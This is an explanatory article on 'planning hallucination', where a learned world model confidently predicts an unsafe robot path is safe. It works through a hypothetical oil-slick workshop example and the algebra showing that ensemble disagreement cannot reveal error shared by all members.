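# Planning hallucination: why learned models can confidently predict a safe path that is unsafe, and why ensemble agreement does not reveal it

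## What is a planning hallucination?

A planning hallucination is a plan that a machine's learned model of its surroundings predicts to be safe, with little reported uncertainty, but that proves unsafe when the machine carries it out. The learned model, called a *world model* or a learned dynamics model, is a program that takes the state of a scene and an action and predicts what will happen next. It is nearly always a neural network. A second program, the *planner*, tries out sequences of actions in the world model and picks the one with the best predicted result. The machine then acts on that choice, so an error in the prediction can cause a wrong movement.

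Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms survive by holding "working models" of the physical world in their minds. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces the idea from Craik to Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture, in which an agent learned a model from real experience and then practised on experience the model generated. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a neural network's simulation of its environment, and the approach entered mainstream deep learning. The term "world model" now also covers video generators, physics engines and language models that improvise games. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds such systems, calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI".

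For planning, a narrow sense is enough. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define a world model as a learned probability distribution. With words in place of their symbols, it is

$$P(\text{next state, next observation, reward} \mid \text{current state, action})$$

where the upright bar means "given". For each pair of a current state and an action, the network assigns probabilities to the next state, to the next observation (a camera image, say) and to the reward, a number for how well the task is going. The real environment follows a rule of the same form, and nobody can read that rule off directly. The network approximates it from recordings.

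### One turn of the planning cycle

Suppose a small wheeled robot carries parts across a workshop. Its engineers trained a world model on several months of recordings of it driving, all made on a dry floor. Now a machine has leaked a thin film of oil across the aisle to the delivery bench, where the aisle bends left past an open stairwell. The robot takes this bend easily when the floor is dry, but on the oil its wheels will slide and it will go straight ahead and down the stairs.

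The cycle starts with an observation, which consists of a camera image and the current wheel speeds. An *encoder* compresses the image into a *latent state*, a compact list of numbers in which the world model makes its predictions. The model in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) reduces each colour image of 224 by 224 pixels from about 150,000 values to a code of 64 by 64 numbers, or about 4,000 values. Any information the encoder drops is unavailable to every later step. Training on dry floors does not teach the encoder to keep a faint sheen, so the robot's latent state may well describe a clean aisle.

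The planner proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the latent state after the first one. The model then starts from that prediction to predict the result of the second action, and so on to the end of the sequence. The resulting chain of predicted states is a *rollout*, and people in the field call the process imagination. Because each prediction depends on the one before, an early mistake carries forward. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) shows an example from a simulated maze. The imagined agent and the real one match at first, but by step 17 the imagined agent has drifted into a part of the maze that the real one never visits, even though each predicted state still looks ordinary.

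The planner then scores each rollout, perhaps adding points for progress towards the bench and subtracting many for a collision or a fall. A common search procedure, the cross-entropy method, draws many random action sequences, keeps the best-scoring ones, draws new sequences close to those, and repeats. Here the choice is between the short way along the aisle and a detour round the far side of the workshop. In every recording, turning the wheels left turned the robot left, so in every rollout along the aisle the model predicts that the robot crosses the oil safely. No rollout contains a fall and the detour takes longer, so the planner chooses the aisle.

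The robot then executes the first action of the winning sequence, and usually only the first, before observing again and replanning. Engineers call this model predictive control. Replanning helps somewhat. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compares planners over episodes of up to 100 control steps. A planner that saw only the first image and predicted five steps ahead succeeded in 23% of episodes. Observing and replanning at every step raised this to 30%. Predicting thirty steps ahead without observing again succeeded in 36%, but took six times the rollout computation. Observing again corrected the planner's starting point each time, but a five-step rollout still gave too little information about a distant target.

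The oil patch illustrates a different limit of feedback. At every step down the aisle, the new image shows the robot where the model predicted it would be, and no observation contradicts the model until the wheels are already sliding.

### Who plans this way

The robot uses its world model to plan while it is working. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from two other uses. In learning in imagination, experience generated by the model trains a policy (a direct mapping from situations to actions), which may never use the model again. In evaluation, the model is used to test a policy that someone else built. A flaw in the world model matters in all three, but planning is the only one in which the planner searches through the model's predictions just before the machine moves.

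As of late 2026, researchers are actively studying this first use. In *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) from New York University, Meta and AMI Labs test planning on three sets of navigation and manipulation tasks. One of their models proposes nearby states that the robot could reach, and a second finds the actions that lead to them. They report a 135% gain in performance over model predictive control with a single world model. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* also describes a division of labour that suits today's robot policies. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, proposes several action sequences. The world model then scores each sequence against the target, and the robot executes the highest-scoring one.

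Industry puts much of its emphasis on using world models for what Wang and colleagues call learning and evaluation, rather than for planning. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), for example, presents simulated worlds as a place to train and test robot policies before and after deployment. None of these sources describes a commercial product that chooses its actions by searching a learned world model at run time. The evidence on planning hallucination therefore comes from benchmarks and laboratory robots, and applying it to products is an inference.

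### Reported uncertainty

Many world models estimate how uncertain each prediction is. Wang and colleagues divide this uncertainty into the usual two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself. A rubber wheel on a gritty floor lands slightly to the left or right of its target, and more recordings would describe that scatter better but not reduce it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The robot's engineers could remove most of the model's uncertainty about oil by recording the robot on an oily floor for an afternoon.

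A single network can learn to output a range of outcomes, but that range mainly reflects the scatter in its training data. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, engineers commonly train an *ensemble* of several models for the same task, usually on the same data. The models differ only in their random starting weights and in the order or resampling of the data. Engineers then measure *disagreement*, the spread of the models' predictions for the same input. They expect the models to agree where the data determine the answer and to diverge where the data don't constrain them.

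Suppose the robot carries five such models, and each predicts how far the robot will be from the left-hand wall after the bend. The predictions are 1.98, 1.99, 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 metres. Their standard deviation is about a centimetre and a half, which an engineer could reasonably read as confidence. But the robot slides, and it is nearly a metre further out than predicted when it reaches the top stair. All five models learned from the same dry floor, so they are wrong by nearly the same amount in the same direction. The spread measures only how the predictions differ from one another, so it does not reveal the error they share.

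### Three conditions

A plan is a planning hallucination if three things hold together:

1. The world model predicts that the plan is safe: the rollout enters no unsafe state, or does so with a probability below the accepted limit.
2. The plan is in fact unsafe: the same actions, carried out in the real environment, lead to harm with a probability above that limit.
3. Reported uncertainty is low: whatever signal the system computes stays under the level at which the machine would stop, slow down or ask for help.

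The second condition refers to probability because a robot can have an accident even when its model is accurate. If the model predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance of a slip and the robot slips on its thousandth trip, the forecast was still good.

The third condition depends on the system as well as on the model. The oil patch plan is a hallucination in a system that relies on an ensemble to catch errors, but the same plan is a flagged risk if a sensor measures the floor's grip and raises an alarm. Nobody can check the second condition from inside the rollout. Alrasheed and colleagues call this kind of error silent because it surfaces only when the true future arrives, and by then a planner may have acted on it.

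Some other failures look like planning hallucination from the outside. Suppose two of the five models predict a clean turn and three predict a slide. If the planner takes the aisle anyway, the robot falls just as far as it would after a hallucination, but the prediction was uncertain. The planner ignored the warning in the models' disagreement, so the planner needs fixing. Ordinary errors are more common and less serious. The model is confident and wrong, but the robot only arrives a second late or stops five centimetres short of the bench. An overcautious model that predicts a fall on a sound floor is also wrong, but the result is a detour.

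A planner can also choose a bad path when the model's prediction is correct but the goal is wrong. For example, if a power cable lies across the aisle, the model may correctly predict that the robot will drive over it and tear it loose. If the scoring rule has no penalty for torn cables, the planner will choose that path even with a perfect world model.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, draw a similar boundary for language models. They reserve the word hallucination for a false picture of the world and distinguish it from planning errors (right picture, poor choice of action), ignored instructions, and incentive errors, in which training has rewarded confident answers however uncertain the model is. In their scheme, the robot on the oil would be a world-modelling error, even though the error appears in a plan, and what they call a planning error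 falls outside the three conditions.

They also respond to the view that hallucination is mainly a calibration problem, in which systems guess when they should abstain. They argue that an agent that admits its uncertainty may still fail at its task, because its model of the world lacks the button it needs to press. This argument has less force for a robot near a stairwell. Failing to deliver a box of parts is much better than falling down the stairs, and admitting uncertainty would have been enough to prevent the fall. The third condition therefore adds that the system lacks doubt about the false picture described in the first two, since that doubt could have made the error harmless.

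The oil patch is a hypothetical example, and Wang and colleagues offer another. A robot approaches a partly hidden obstacle, but its internal state loses the obstacle's position, so the model predicts a clear path. A delay in execution then leaves the robot no time to stop. This error comes from the robot's memory, whereas the workshop robot's error comes from its recordings.

*World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises tests from the WorldOracle benchmark. Researchers gave a world model the starting scene and exact movements of a real robot arm that had reached for a piece of fruit and missed. The model generated a video of the gripper lifting the fruit. Seven leading models routinely made errors of this kind. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm and 45.4 for the object it was handling. O'Shei attributes the errors to training on demonstration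 recordings that mostly show success, so models learn to predict that an object will move with a gripper that closes near it, a problem similar to the dry floor example. The tests show that the models make false predictions, but the scores don't measure the models' uncertainty, so they don't establish whether the third condition holds.

### Where the term comes from

"Hallucination" entered this field as a neutral word for simulated experience. In 2014 Erin Talvitie proposed Hallucinated Replay, which trains a model on its own imperfect predictions so that it handles them better during rollouts. By 2020 the word was also being used for a problem in learning. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) proposed the Hallucinated Value Hypothesis. A Dyna-style agent keeps a value for each state, which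 is its estimate of the reward to come. Some simulated states may be ones the agent can never reach, so experience has never corrected their values. According to the hypothesis, an agent that adjusts the values of real states towards these arbitrary values learns to act badly. In the paper's experiments, the versions of Dyna that did this failed when the model was imperfect, but a version that simulated backwards from real states did not.

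*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea of hallucination to plans. In the grid game they use, an agent must collect a sword and a shield before it fights a monster, and it cannot put either one down. A model that proposes intermediate goals may propose a state without the sword to an agent that already holds it. The agent then builds a plan that passes through a state it cannot reach, which the researchers call a delusional plan. They name safety as one of the things at stake.

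The exact phrase "planning hallucination" appears in January 2026 with another meaning. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, use it for language-model agents that invent facts while laying out a task or split the task into the wrong subgoals. The nearest match to the three conditions comes from July. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* names "hallucinated planning" as the principal failure mode of long-horizon planning, with a policy that is optimal in imagination and infeasible or unsafe in the environment. It proposes to measure the problem by a value gap,

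$$\Delta_H = \left| V_{\hat p, H} - V_{P^*, H} \right|$$

the difference between the reward a policy collects over $H$ steps inside the model $\hat p$ and the reward it collects over $H$ steps in the real environment $P^*$. If a delivery earns 10 points and a fall costs 100, the oil patch opens a gap of 110. The measure registers how much the model was wrong about the outcome. It takes no account of how confident the model was.

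Usage has not settled, and the 2026 definitions of hallucination itself differ. Hansen and Wang count any output that is fluent and plausible "yet decoupled from reality", and sort such outputs into three kinds by the stage of the model that fails. Alrasheed and colleagues count only predictions that the true dynamics could not have produced, such as a passage through a wall. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) defines a hallucination as any action that brings the task no closer to completion, so even a safe lap of the workshop would count if it did not advance the robot's task.

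*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, April 2026) ties the phrase most directly to safety. It uses "long-horizon planning hallucination" for errors that compound as an imagined plan gets longer, until the agent carries out a plan that sounds plausible but is physically wrong. Part of that discussion concerns agents that act on an uncertain prediction as though it were certain, which the third condition excludes. Parmar's driving scenario fits the definition much better. A sticker on a road sign alters a few pixels, the encoder produces a misleading latent state, and the world model predicts an empty lane. The rollout shows several seconds of safe passage with high confidence, and the car changes lanes into oncoming traffic. An attacker causes the error in this scenario, but a gap in the recordings can cause the same error.

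The scenario is an illustration, and the paper is mostly a survey, as Parmar acknowledges. Its one experiment measures how long a disturbance to a single input persists in a model's internal state. Parmar nudged the first observation given to a small recurrent network with randomly initialised weights, followed the error for 30 steps, and compared it with the error in a network without memory. The ratio was 2.26 at the first step, 1.01 at the second and 0.02 by the fifth. So the disturbance faded quickly, whereas a compounding error would be expected to grow. Parmar fairly objects that planners rely on the early steps, though the effect on total reward was tiny (0.0009 on a base of about −0.51). A probe of a debugging version of DreamerV3, a widely used world model, gave a first-step ratio of only 0.03 with synthetic images. The experiment contains no hazard and no path that a model predicts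 to be safe, so it cannot be used to estimate how often planning hallucinations happen.

Parmar recommends using ensembles, or other models that estimate their own uncertainty, and having the system halt or hand over to a human when a rollout's epistemic uncertainty exceeds a set limit. According to the accompanying checklist, fewer than 1% of rollouts in use should exceed the limit without human review. This is reasonable advice for an ensemble whose members disagree in unfamiliar situations. But the workshop robot's five models agree to within a couple of centimetres that the aisle is safe, so a monitor that relies on disagreement doesn't stop the robot from driving onto the oil.

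## What does agreement among ensemble members measure?

Agreement among ensemble members shows that their predictions depend little on what differed in their training, such as the random starting weights. The predictions can still be far from the truth, as some short algebra shows.

### Shared and private error

Take one planned path and one number that the models predict about it. Let that number be the clearance, the gap between the robot's side and the nearest obstacle at the tightest point of the path. Write $y$ for the true clearance and $M$ for the number of models. The prediction of model $j$ is then

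$$f_j = y + c + u_j$$

where $c$ is the *shared error*, the part of the error that all the models have in common, and $u_j$ is the *private error* of model $j$. The private errors have an average of zero and a variance of $s^2$, and they vary independently from one model to the next. This is less restrictive than it looks, because anything that pushes all the models the same way goes into $c$.

Engineers measure disagreement by comparing each prediction with the ensemble's average, $\bar f = y + c + \bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the average private error. The difference is

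$$f_j - \bar f = u_j - \bar u$$

The true clearance and the shared error have both cancelled. The usual measure of spread, the sample variance, adds up the squares of these differences and divides by $M-1$. The sum has an expected value of $Ms^2 - M(s^2/M) = (M-1)s^2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{sample variance}] = s^2$$

whatever the value of $c$.

The error of the ensemble's average is $c + \bar u$, and its square is $c^2 + 2c\bar u + \bar u^2$. The middle term is zero on average and the last term averages $s^2/M$, which gives

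$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar f - y)^2\right] = c^2 + \frac{s^2}{M}$$

Adding members shrinks the second term towards zero and leaves the first as it was.

### Five models and a pillar

Suppose the oil in the workshop has spread to another bend, beside a concrete pillar. On the oil, the planned path would take the robot's side 20 centimetres into the pillar, so the true clearance is −0.20 m. The five models, all trained on a dry floor, predict clearances of 0.78, 0.80, 0.79, 0.82 and 0.81 m.

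The predictions average 0.80 m and differ from that average by −0.02, 0.00, −0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 m. The squared differences add up to 0.0010, so the sample variance is 0.0010/4 = 0.00025 and the standard deviation is about 0.016 m. The average is wrong by 1.00 m, about 63 times the standard deviation. An engineer who allowed two standard deviations either way would expect a clearance between 0.77 and 0.83 m, but the robot would hit the pillar.

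Using a hundred models instead of five would barely help, because it would cut $s^2/M$ from 0.00005 to 0.0000025 square metres while $c^2$ stayed at 1 square metre. It would improve the estimate of $s$, which is rough with five models. If the private errors follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of five predictions falls between about 0.35 and 1.67 times the true value in 95% of cases. But the extra models would give no information about $c$. If the true clearance were 0.80 m and the shared error were zero, the models could produce exactly the same five numbers, so no calculation on the predictions alone can distinguish the two situations.

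The same limit appears in networks that approximate calculations in particle physics. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a network too inflexible to fit its target had a fixed bias, and an ensemble of such networks had the same bias.

### Two older decompositions

Statisticians have known the main point for decades. The best-known version splits the expected squared error of a single model into three parts:

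$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) traces this formula to Geman and colleagues (1992). If the model were retrained many times, each time on a fresh set of recordings from the same source, the variance would be the scatter of the predictions around their average. The bias is the distance from that average to the best possible prediction, and the noise is the randomness that even the best prediction leaves. Disagreement in an ensemble can estimate the variance, or part of it, but not the bias.

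In 1996 Ueda and Nakano extended the formula to ensembles by adding a term for how far the members' errors move together. If each member has bias $b$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$, the expected squared error of the average (leaving out noise) is

$$b^2 + \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{M}$$

and the expected sample variance is $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.9, disagreement captures a tenth of the variance, and extra members can remove at most that tenth. The other nine tenths behave just like bias from the ensemble's point of view, and in the notation used above they are part of $c$.

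A second result needs no assumptions about where the errors come from. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, proved that for any single input

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j (f_j - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_j (f_j - \bar f)^2$$

The squared error of the average prediction equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the *ambiguity*. This follows from writing $f_j - y$ as $(f_j - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$, squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero. At the pillar, the members' average squared error is 1.0002 and the ambiguity is 0.0002, so combining the five models reduces the squared error by 0.02%, to 1.0000.

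Krogh and Vedelsby valued the ambiguity because computing it doesn't require the true answers, but for the same reason it can't reveal an error that all the members share. They point out that a strongly biased ensemble has a small ambiguity, since its networks have learned very similar functions and agree even on inputs outside the training set. The left side of the identity can't be negative, so the ambiguity is never larger than the members' average squared error. High disagreement therefore proves that some members are badly wrong, but their error can also be large when they agree.

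Many world models predict probabilities, and engineers train those on losses other than squared error. Wood and colleagues show that the same pattern holds for several other losses, including cross-entropy, the usual one for probabilities. The expected loss is the average bias plus the average variance minus a diversity term, and the diversity term doesn't depend on the correct answer. The pattern does not hold when the loss is a count of right and wrong answers, because the effect of diversity then depends on the correct answers.

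### Why the estimates are incomplete

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, use this algebra to criticize most current practice. They distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty. The examples and last column in the table below apply these categories to the workshop robot, whose models all learned from the same set of recordings.

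| Source | Example in the workshop | Does disagreement include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error: no setting of the network fits the truth | The network cannot represent grip that varies across the floor | No |
| Estimation bias: training systematically misses the best setting | Training smooths over a sharp change in grip | No |
| Data uncertainty: the training set could have come out differently | The recordings happen to contain few fast left turns | No |
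| Procedural uncertainty: training involves random choices | Each model starts from different weights | Yes |
| Distributional uncertainty: conditions have changed since training | There is now oil on the floor | Not reliably |

The criticism covers what the paper calls *second-order* methods, which represent uncertainty as a distribution over possible predictions. Ensembles belong to this family, and so do most Bayesian neural networks. In a typical ensemble each member outputs a mean $\hat f$ and a variance $\hat\sigma^2$ for the scatter it expects. Engineers then split the total variance in two:

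$$\text{total} = \underbrace{\text{average of the } \hat\sigma^2}_{\text{aleatoric estimate}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of the } \hat f}_{\text{epistemic estimate}}$$

The right-hand side of the formula uses only the models' own outputs, so it cannot measure bias, which is the distance from those outputs to the truth. Contrary to a common view, Jiménez and colleagues argue that bias is not necessarily negligible in a large neural network that can approximate almost any function, because this flexibility addresses only approximation error. Training on a finite data set also requires regularisation (techniques such as stopping early or keeping weights small, which prevent the network from fitting noise), and regularisation introduces estimation bias even when the network could in principle represent the truth.

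The missing bias doesn't simply disappear. Where there are training data, it ends up in the aleatoric estimate. Such a network usually learns its variance by minimising

$$\frac{(y_i - \hat f)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{\log \hat\sigma^2}{2}$$

averaged over the training examples, where $y_i$ is an observed outcome. For a given mean prediction, the best value of $\hat\sigma^2$ is the average squared gap between observation and prediction. That gap contains both the real scatter $\sigma^2$ and any systematic error in the mean, so if $f$ is the true mean,

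$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2] = \sigma^2 + (f - \hat f)^2$$

Suppose the robot's real position after a turn varies with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the model's mean is off by 30 cm. The network learns a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.30^2}$, or about 30 cm, all of which is counted as randomness. An engineer would conclude that it can't be reduced, but a better model would remove nearly all of it.

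This is the milder case, because a planner that looks at the total variance would still leave a wide margin around the pillar, so the plan would not meet the third condition for a planning hallucination. The formula also implies a worse case, in which both estimates are low at the same time. This can happen because the network learns its variance from its errors on the training examples. Those errors are small on a dry floor, and no training example with oil produced a large one.

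The paper's other complaint concerns the variance itself. Imagine repeating the whole procedure with fresh recordings. Part of the predictions' variance comes from the random choices in training ($V_{\text{proc}}$) and part from which recordings the engineers happened to collect ($V_{\text{data}}$). All members of an ordinary ensemble learn from the same recordings, so they share whatever accidents those contain. In terms of the earlier formula, $c$ is the bias $b$ plus one draw of this accidental error, and over many repetitions the expected squared error of the ensemble's average is

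$$b^2 + V_{\text{data}} + \frac{V_{\text{proc}}}{M}$$

Disagreement estimates $V_{\text{proc}}$, which is the only term that extra members reduce.

### A test with a known answer

To check this, Jiménez and colleagues used an artificial problem in which they knew the truth. The target was

$$y = \sin\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \text{noise}$$

with a noise variance of $x^4$ and $x$ between 0 and 1. The curve oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and flattens out on the right, where the noise is strong. A good method should therefore report high epistemic uncertainty on the left and high aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

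In one experiment, an ensemble of ten networks was trained on one data set. For comparison, ten networks were trained on each of 20 separate data sets, and the scatter of these 200 networks includes both kinds of variance. On the left, the ensemble missed the true curve, yet its estimated epistemic uncertainty was low. Its estimated aleatoric uncertainty was high there instead, although the true noise was close to zero.

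With 100 training examples, the ensemble's average epistemic variance was 0.007, compared with 0.041 for the comparison networks. With 500 examples, the figures were 0.004 and 0.013. Training each member on a different resample of the same data did not increase the ensemble's variance, which was 0.006 with 100 examples and 0.003 with 500.

The paper also lists the ensemble's average bias, 0.147 with 100 examples and 0.100 with 500. The square root of the variance, which has the same units as the bias, is about 0.08 and 0.06 respectively. Averaged over all inputs, the bias was therefore less than twice the spread, compared with a factor of 63 at the pillar. The serious failure was local, on the stretch of curve that the networks had not learned.

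A second test used records of about 1.2 million New York taxi trips. The researchers split the records into 100 separate parts and trained five networks on each to predict how long a trip would take. The predictions of these 500 networks had an average variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from random choices in training. An ordinary ensemble trained on one percent of the records had a variance of 0.0083, which is close to the part from random training choices and about two thirds of the total. None of these variances includes bias.

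They recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on how much there is to learn, and checking for bias separately. This advice fits ensembles better than it fits the eight tested methods as a group. On the artificial problem with 100 examples, two Bayesian methods (the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo) gave variances of 4.2 and 2.1, at least fifty times the comparison value. The researchers attribute these high estimates to the methods' failure to learn the function, so a large estimate can also be a poor measure of how much the data leave uncertain.

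### A dispute over words

Part of the confusion comes from the word "epistemic". In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) define aleatoric uncertainty as the true variance of the outcome given the inputs, and count everything else as epistemic, including bias. They explain that earlier writers also used "epistemic" to cover uncertainty about how the whole system behaves. The meaning narrowed when deep networks arrived, because many researchers assumed that a network could always represent the right model, so only its parameters were uncertain. Gruber and colleagues object that this holds only if the inputs include every relevant feature, measured without error. The workshop robot's latent state may well omit the sheen of the oil, in which case no choice of parameters can recover it.

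Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* that epistemic uncertainty consists of bias and variance, but they report that Bayesian and ensemble methods mainly quantify the variance. Because the term can refer to both components or only to the variance, an engineer who sees low "epistemic uncertainty" on a screen can't tell whether the model has little left to learn or the ensemble members merely agree.

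The two meanings can give very different values. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) defines epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor. For squared error, this is the squared distance between the model's prediction and the true mean. At the pillar it is 1.00 square metre, while the sample variance of the five models' predictions is 0.00025 square metres, 4,000 times smaller.

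Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as uncertainty that is "reducible by more data", but this definition doesn't specify which data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, illustrates the problem with a puzzle. All the training examples come from one place, where the outcomes are coin flips, but the model has to predict an outcome at a second place, where a hidden bit decides the outcomes. By the standard measure, the uncertainty about that prediction is entirely epistemic. More examples from the first place never reduce it, but a single observation at the second place does, because it reveals the bit. Similarly, another year of driving on a dry floor would give the workshop robot's models no information about oil.

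Young then trained groups of eight small networks on a slightly noisy version of the puzzle. Their disagreement, measured in nats (a unit of information), fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. The networks agreed because training drove all of them to the same best answer, which in this puzzle is fifty-fifty. The experiment is strong evidence against using disagreement to measure missing knowledge, but it is not an example of a confident error, because a planner that predicted a fifty-fifty chance of collision would stop even if its models agreed.

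### Would a Bayesian model do better?

An ensemble roughly approximates Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of a model's parameters and updates these probabilities as data arrive. The updated distribution is called the posterior. Exact Bayesian inference would remove the random effects of training, but it may not remove false confidence.

It does so only if one of the settings is right. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews what happens otherwise. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows around the setting

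$$\theta_{\text{KLD}} = \arg\min_\theta \mathrm{KLD}\big(g \,\|\, p(\cdot;\theta)\big)$$

where $g$ is the process that really produced the data, $p(\cdot;\theta)$ is the model with setting $\theta$, and KLD is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. In other words, the posterior settles on the least bad model available. Its ranges no longer contain the right value at the stated rate, and more data generally don't cure the problem.

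*A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) gives a driving example in which the road splits and the model assumes a single bell curve. Suppose recorded drivers pass an obstacle one metre to its left or right, equally often. The best-fitting bell curve is centred on the obstacle and has a standard deviation of one metre. After 10,000 recordings, the posterior for the centre has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$ metres, or one centimetre. The model's epistemic uncertainty about the centre is then very small, even though no recorded driver passed through it. As in the regression test, the misfit appears in the aleatoric part, here the one-metre scatter, so a planner that used only the epistemic part would miss it.

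A posterior can also concentrate almost entirely on one wrong model when another is just as good. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a learner who must choose between two equally bad descriptions of a random process. Suppose the process is a fair coin, and the learner considers only two possibilities, heads 80% of the time or heads 20% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds for the first by four, and each tail divides them by four. An unremarkable 55 heads and 45 tails in 100 flips leaves odds of $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, in favour of the first. Five models drawn from that posterior would almost certainly agree that the coin comes up heads 80% of the time.

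Some remedies give the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power $w$ below one. Jewson describes several ways to choose $w$. In the driving example, a $w$ of 0.01 widens the posterior from one centimetre to ten, but its centre stays on the obstacle. *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (2024) addresses processes with almost no randomness, where existing methods fail. It builds an ensemble from settings that are each optimal for a single data point. If no one setting can fit all the points, the members have to differ, so their spread reflects the misfit. This is an exception to the pattern, but it relies on data points that expose the misfit, and the dry-floor recordings contain none for oil.

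*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) argues that statisticians have to check their models by means other than Bayesian updating, because every model is false to some degree. Likewise, information about an ensemble's $c$ has to come from outside the group of models that share it.

### When disagreement is still useful

Disagreement is still a good warning when the private errors are large compared with the shared one. Suppose the true clearance at another pillar is again −0.20 m, but the five models predict 0.45, −0.70, 0.10, −0.95 and 0.35 m. The standard deviation is about 0.64 m, and a sensible planner would take another path.

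Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks to reproduce a square wave from 200 random examples, and found a strong though imperfect correlation between the networks' disagreement and their error. In another test, they selected each new training example by taking, from 800 random inputs, the one on which the networks disagreed most. The networks learned the curve better this way than from randomly chosen examples.

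Young's analysis of a simple case shows why disagreement often rises in unfamiliar situations, and why its size is hard to interpret. Take linear models with more weights than training examples, and train them until they fit the examples exactly. Training changes the weights only in directions that the examples constrain. In every other direction the weights keep their random starting values, so the models differ there. For an input $x$ the variance of their predictions is

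$$\alpha^2 \, \|P x\|^2$$

where $Px$ is the part of the input in the unconstrained directions and $\alpha$ is the scale of the starting weights. Halving $\alpha$ cuts the variance to a quarter, although nothing about the world has changed. Ensembles of 256 models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. An alarm threshold that works for one ensemble may therefore be far too high for another.

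Disagreement among ensemble members can also capture a larger share of their error as models grow. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits language models' avoidable prediction loss into a part that disagreement captures and a part, shared by the members, that it misses. Both parts shrink with model size, but the missed part shrinks faster. The paper's fitted curves for Delphi, a family of openly available models, imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts disagreement by about 37% and the missed part by about 53%. The result depends on an estimate of how predictable text is at best, and it describes averages over ordinary text, so it doesn't show how a world model would behave on one rare and dangerous path.

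Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured disagreement when engineers save money by training the members together before separating them. Members separated halfway through training disagree about 63% less than fully independent members. This drop comes from the shared training, but a monitor could easily report it as greater certainty.

Shared error does less harm when a planner only has to compare two paths. If the models overestimate the clearance on both by the same amount, the error cancels in the difference. A similar effect may explain why *Wrong Together* (2026), which tested language models that simulate human users, found that disagreement predicted errors in comparisons better than errors in absolute levels. In the workshop, the errors don't cancel, because the models are wrong by a metre about the oily aisle and right about the dry detour. Even when the models rank the paths correctly,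 the robot still needs clearance above zero on the path it takes.

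## Why do separately trained models make the same mistake?

Models in an ensemble make the same mistake because of what they have in common. They usually learn from the same recordings, taken with the same sensors, and often process every image with the same encoder. They also tend to share an architecture and training method, so they may make similar predictions even where the recordings don't determine the right one.

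### What the recordings leave out

The workshop robot's recordings contain no oil. Engineers often train each member on its own *bootstrap resample*, which they make by drawing recordings at random from the full set, with repeats, until they have as many as they started with. From a large set of $n$ recordings, the chance that a resample misses any particular one is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

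and the chance that it misses all of $k$ particular recordings is about $e^{-k}$. If a single recording showed the robot sliding on oil, about 37% of the models would never see it, and the ensemble might well disagree about oil. If five recordings did, fewer than 1% of the models would miss them all. If none did, as in the workshop, every model would train without oil however the engineers drew the resamples.

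Models often disagree about a scene that looks unlike their training data, so the dangerous gaps in that data are the ones where a scene looks ordinary and every model applies the familiar rule to it.

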